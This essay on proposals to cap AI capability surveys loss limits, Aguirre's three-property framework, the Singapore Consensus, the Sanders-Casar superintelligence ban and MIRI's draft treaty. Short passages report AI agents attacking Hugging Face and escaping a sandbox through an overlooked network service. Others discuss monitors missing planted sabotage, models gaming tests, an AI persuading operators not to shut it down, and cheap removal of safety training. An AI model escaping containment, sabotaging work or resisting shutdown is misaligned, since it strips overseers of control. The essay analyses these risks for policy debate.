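Some changes would be hard to classify as cheating. A company might train a model to predict several words at once, which might make its score on predicting the next word a worse measure of what it can do. The way a model divides text into tokens also affects its score. If a model treats "teacup" as one token and gives it a probability of 0.25, the loss per token is 1.39. If another model divides the word into "tea" and "cup" and gives each piece a probability of 0.5, the loss per token is 0.69. The second prediction looks twice as good, although both models give the whole word the same probability. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim points out, so comparing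 loss per token would make Anthropic seem closer to any limit. Companies can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Larsen and colleagues also think an outside body could easily create a common set of test data.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about the research companies would do while they waited. A limit on trained models doesn't stop a company from discovering better ways to train them. After a year, it might have a year's worth of unused methods, and if the limit rose or the agreement collapsed, it could very quickly make much of the progress that had been delayed. Someone could also steal the methods in the meantime. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, considers this a reason to limit the computing power companies devote to research, rather than the models they train. But Larsen and colleagues acknowledge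 that almost every way of slowing AI builds up some unused capacity. Under a compute limit, for example, a company could quickly move its chips back to research.

They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build smarter systems despite the limit. Even so, they conclude that the proposal would be good if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though the alternatives would be better. Companies currently have no shared standard, and once they had one, they could add to it.

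### Limiting capability instead of risk

A limit on capability avoids many of the arguments that risk limits have caused. Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether the evidence supported a rating of "very low" risk, and neither could settle this by measurement, but two auditors with the same model and the same text should calculate the same loss. The limit would also apply before anyone used the model, so it would cover the unreleased systems that worried employees in November. And a pretrained model has not yet had the reinforcement learning that teaches models to pass tests, so it probably can't falsify its loss as easily as the results of a safety test.

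Like any fixed limit, this one would stop a company with excellent security and monitoring at the same capability level as a company with neither, even if the first company's next model would have been safe. The limit would also do nothing about the risk from models below it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the one that escaped in September already existed when OpenAI made its proposal, so a limit set beyond the current frontier would permit them.

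A fixed minimum loss would also become more permissive each year, as companies learned to get more out of a model with the same loss. The fixed baselines in OpenAI's safety framework prevent risk from creeping upward unnoticed, but a fixed loss would not. To hold capability steady, companies would have to keep raising the minimum loss, which would allow less capability from pretraining. They would probably resist this, because it could prohibit models they had already built.

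Justifying a particular capability limit, like justifying a cap on research compute, requires some view of how much risk is acceptable. This is why Koessler and colleagues advise developers to set risk thresholds first. Pachocki explains why he expects important changes around 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not say how likely those changes are to cause a catastrophe or what likelihood he would accept.

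The milestone raises the same question. A monitor that catches 95 percent of planted sabotage is good enough only if missing the other 5 percent is tolerable, which depends on how much damage one missed attempt could do. Still, a test of a monitor is much narrower than a safety case for a whole company, and outsiders could repeat it. The companies would need to agree on the test and the passing score before any of them had a model waiting, and someone other than the company that wanted to proceed would have to run the test. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name nobody for that job. Kaplan suggests evaluators embedded in the companies.

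## Proposals to build less than the maximum on purpose

Under OpenAI's evolving limits, companies would still build the most capable models that existing safeguards allowed. An older proposal, made in the 2010s by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have the builders of the first very powerful AI give it only the capability its task requires. He argued that each extra ability makes such a system more dangerous, so the builders should choose the plan that calls for the least dangerous thinking by the machine. For example, a system that designs new materials does not need to understand its operators' psychology. The similar rule of least privilege in computer security gives each program only the access it needs.

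### Safe but too weak to matter

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, warns that it is easy to make AI safe by making it useless, since people can already build systems that won't destroy the world. He argues that it is hard to build a safe system that is also powerful enough to end the period in which somebody else's AI could kill everyone.

Soares calls a general AI "safe" if deploying it carries no more than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He uses this threshold to show where the difficulty lies, not to propose an acceptable level of risk. It would be absurdly lax as a standard, since a system at the limit would cause at least 500 million expected deaths. He thinks developers who get below 50 percent have probably done so by keeping their system too weak to be useful. If the system is powerful enough to matter, they have probably solved most of the problem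 of giving an AI the right aims, and it should be easy to make the risk dramatically lower.

He compares this to a circuit that gives the right answer 51 percent of the time, which engineers can usually make far more reliable. For example, if the errors are independent, they can run it about 13,500 times and take the majority answer, which will be right 99 percent of the time. That method can't be used on a system whose first failure could kill a billion people, so lowering the chance of failure from 50 percent to 1 percent may be harder than the comparison suggests.

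Supporters of limited AI answer the charge that it is useless by arguing that limited systems can provide most of what people want from AI, and that laws can stop anyone from building the dangerous kind.

### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, distinguishes three properties of an AI system: autonomy (how independently it acts), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). He thinks a system with high levels of all three would be uncontrollable, and wants nobody to build one until they can guarantee it is safe.

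*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, calls the remaining systems "Tool AI". Systems with one strong property are the least worrying. Those with two are more useful but also more dangerous, and need careful management.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
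| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car that outperforms any human driver | High | Low | High |
| "Oracle" that answers hard questions in any field but takes no action | Low | High | High |
| Agent that does any job as well as an expert, without supervision | High | High | High |

A self-driving car needs autonomy, because nobody can approve each turn of the wheel, and it needs to drive extremely well. It does not need to write software, understand chemistry or persuade people. A faulty car can kill its passengers, but it can't copy itself to other computers or plan to avoid being switched off. Its risk is much easier to measure than a frontier model's, because a regulator can count crashes per million miles.

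Suppose the manufacturer then replaces the driving software with a general agent that can also answer the owner's email, negotiate with garages and write code. The car drives no better, but it now has all three properties, and its crash record is little help in predicting what else the agent might do. Aguirre proposes leaving that agent out.

The division is more useful for judging the risk of losing control of a system than the risk of misuse. A narrow program that designs viruses but takes no action by itself has only one strong property, yet it could help a terrorist. Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous, as chainsaws are, and would strictly limit which powerful systems developers may release for anyone to modify.

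*Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) proposes indefinite hard limits on the computation used to train any single neural network and on the speed at which it runs. Aguirre estimates that training a model like GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ operations, and suggests that this may be near the border between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. Running such a model at the speed people process text takes about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. At a hundred times that speed, it would do more than three months of a person's reading and writing in a day. Both limits are proxies, since neither measures autonomy or generality, and they become less effective as algorithms improve.

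For tools that act on their own, Aguirre also wants guarantees. Keep The Future Human defines a guarantee as a number for the probability of an event "and a reason to believe that number", which is close to what regulators demand of aircraft and reactors. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, such as a proof that a person can always shut the program down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for much larger ones. But even if the off switch were proven to work, the system might still persuade its operator not to use it.

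Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by limiting AI's capability. Biologists and doctors could use powerful tools to speed up their own research, and companies could combine several limited programs into a larger system that people can monitor. He is less sure that society can manage these tools, and his answer is "a clear...maybe".

### The same division in the Singapore Consensus

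The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety, reproduces Aguirre's diagram of the three properties. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. The Consensus says that systems with all three properties are the hardest to align or control, while AlphaFold and a robotic lawn mower are easy to control. It calls the risk of losing control of a self-driving car "negligible" because the car lacks generality.

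It then recommends research on reducing each property:

- **Autonomy:** Developers can run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect.
- **Generality:** They can use "machine unlearning" to suppress a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons.
- **Intelligence:** They can match the model to the task, since many people only want a fact or a summary.

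The contributors admit that these methods are not always reliable. OpenAI's agent, for example, escaped its sandbox in September 2026 through an overlooked network service. The document treats limited systems as one useful option among many, especially for safety-critical work, and unlike Aguirre, it does not call for a ban on combining the three properties.

### A ban until scientists and the public agree

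Other proposals would ban the most capable systems by law. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement within months.

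The condition about public support is unusual, because most policies in this field let companies or officials decide on behalf of the people at risk. But the statement does not specify how to measure that support. A referendum, a vote in Congress and an opinion poll could each produce a different result, and people in other countries would bear the risk too.

The scientific condition needs a definition of "safely". In a 2023 survey, 38 percent of researchers who had published at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at everything. Most gave a lower figure, but if they put the risk at 8 percent, that would not mean they agreed superintelligence was safe. Even if scientists agreed on a probability, they could disagree about whether it was low enough. The statement does not name a body to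 decide when scientists have reached a consensus.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on September 23, 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It is broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence because it includes AI that only matches people.

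The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, and a system with any one of them would be banned. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), they include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company.

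These are capability thresholds with no exceptions for good safeguards. "Could lead to" covers any possibility, however unlikely, so a developer could not defend a model by showing that the danger was small. No evidence would be enough to permit superintelligence itself unless Congress changed the law.

Other advanced AI would be paused temporarily while a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Companies would then submit their plans to the department before development and get its approval before public release. The department, advised by a scientific board, would decide what was safe enough, but the standard for that does not exist yet. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on companies' own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry". He is right about reactors, aircraft and medicines.

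Violators of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence could face up to 20 years in prison. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, and Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement.

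### MIRI's draft agreement

A ban in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all from MIRI, estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They therefore drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China.

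| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |

Coalition members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and allow inspectors into data centers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement would exempt specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

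The agreement would also ban research that advances general AI, because limits on training would not be enough on their own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, within about 15 months a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could match DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many. After four years, it could match a run that would take 81 times as many operations today. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think interviews and whistleblowers could expose most violations because so few people have the skills to do this research.

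The halt might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include several years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. These conditions describe sufficient evidence in more detail than the Statement on Superintelligence does, but two governments would judge that evidence on behalf of everyone else.

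Scher and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable but don't say what chance would be acceptable. They also recognize that a secret project could build superintelligence during the halt, so the council might have to compare the danger of continuing the halt with the danger of ending it. Leaders might then reasonably lift the halt before the evidence met the original standard.

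The agreement follows from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks down the book's argument and finds that it gives much weaker support to two claims that a treaty depends on: that a treaty is the best way to prevent catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now. Scher and colleagues offer some support for the second claim, arguing that waiting would let chips spread and that controls on training do little once somebody has trained a dangerous model.

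### Whether the limits would hold

A system built to be limited may not stay that way. Autonomy is the easiest property to add, because anyone with access to a capable question-answering model can write a short program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answer. Aguirre notes that such "wrappers" can turn language models into agents. The combined systems he recommends have the same problem, since someone else could connect the same parts without the human monitoring.

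Retraining can undo limits built into a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Toh and Jain (2026), cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. According to the Singapore Consensus, even the best unlearning methods withstand only a few hundred steps of retraining. In one study, removing dangerous material from the original training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning it as methods applied after training did.

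The Sanders and Casar bill tries to deal with this by covering systems that people could easily modify. Toh and Jain would instead control access. They would classify each system by its most dangerous feature. People could freely download only the weaker systems, and the strongest would stay on servers where an operator can watch for misuse and cut users off. This would help against most users, but not against an operator who wants the extra capability. A limit on autonomy is therefore only as reliable as the people running the system, whereas substantially raising a model's intelligence usually takes more computation or better algorithms.

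Customers may also prefer the stronger product. A company that offered an excellent assistant for doctors could lose sales to one whose agent handled the whole case. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that limited systems are not always competitive. Aguirre replies that if the law prohibited the most dangerous systems, companies would invest in making smaller ones better and more specialized. That is plausible, but only if the law binds every company. Without such a law, a company that limited its products would face the same commercial pressure as one that paused alone.

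### Existing models and lost benefits

Reason objects that the Sanders and Casar bill would ban AI that people already use. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. The list also includes the capacity to deceive people, which could cover even more models, since read literally it includes a chatbot's ability to bluff at poker. The bill punishes reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

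The bill's supporters could answer that if current models already have these abilities, the law should cover them. Sanders says it would be irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced when their leaders admit they are losing control. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and its broad wording makes it hard to tell which systems would remain legal. The MIRI draft is more careful. Several existing models exceed its limit, but it bans only new training above that limit and lets people keep using those models.

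Delay also postpones benefits, and Aguirre admits that slower progress toward curing diseases is "a real cost". He argues that waiting is still better, because people can build superintelligence later if it proves safe, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent. He also says almost everyone would still benefit. That is true if the delay lasts a few years, but not if it lasts several decades, during which billions of people would die of other causes. Scher and colleagues say a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk but might not be enough. They prefer an agreement that allows a long halt and that leaders can end early.

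### Whether any company aims for less

Among the large companies, Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, came closest to proposing this. In November 2025 its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that it would pursue "humanist superintelligence". He described systems that would focus on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and stay within limits, rather than an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. In Aguirre's terms, Microsoft would pursue very high intelligence while restricting autonomy and generality.

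This was a choice about what kind of AI to build, and it set no measurable limit. Suleyman did not say how much autonomy would be too much or who outside Microsoft would check. Microsoft also sold general-purpose models made by other companies.

LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, planned to build a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. The system could still be general and highly intelligent, so LawZero was giving up autonomy rather than capability as a whole. As a nonprofit, LawZero had less need than a company to sell the strongest product.

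Bengio wants to use such a system to supervise other companies' agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability exceeded a set limit. Somebody would have to choose that limit, and a figure that sounds strict might not be. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day, each with a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, it would cause about ten harmful incidents a day.
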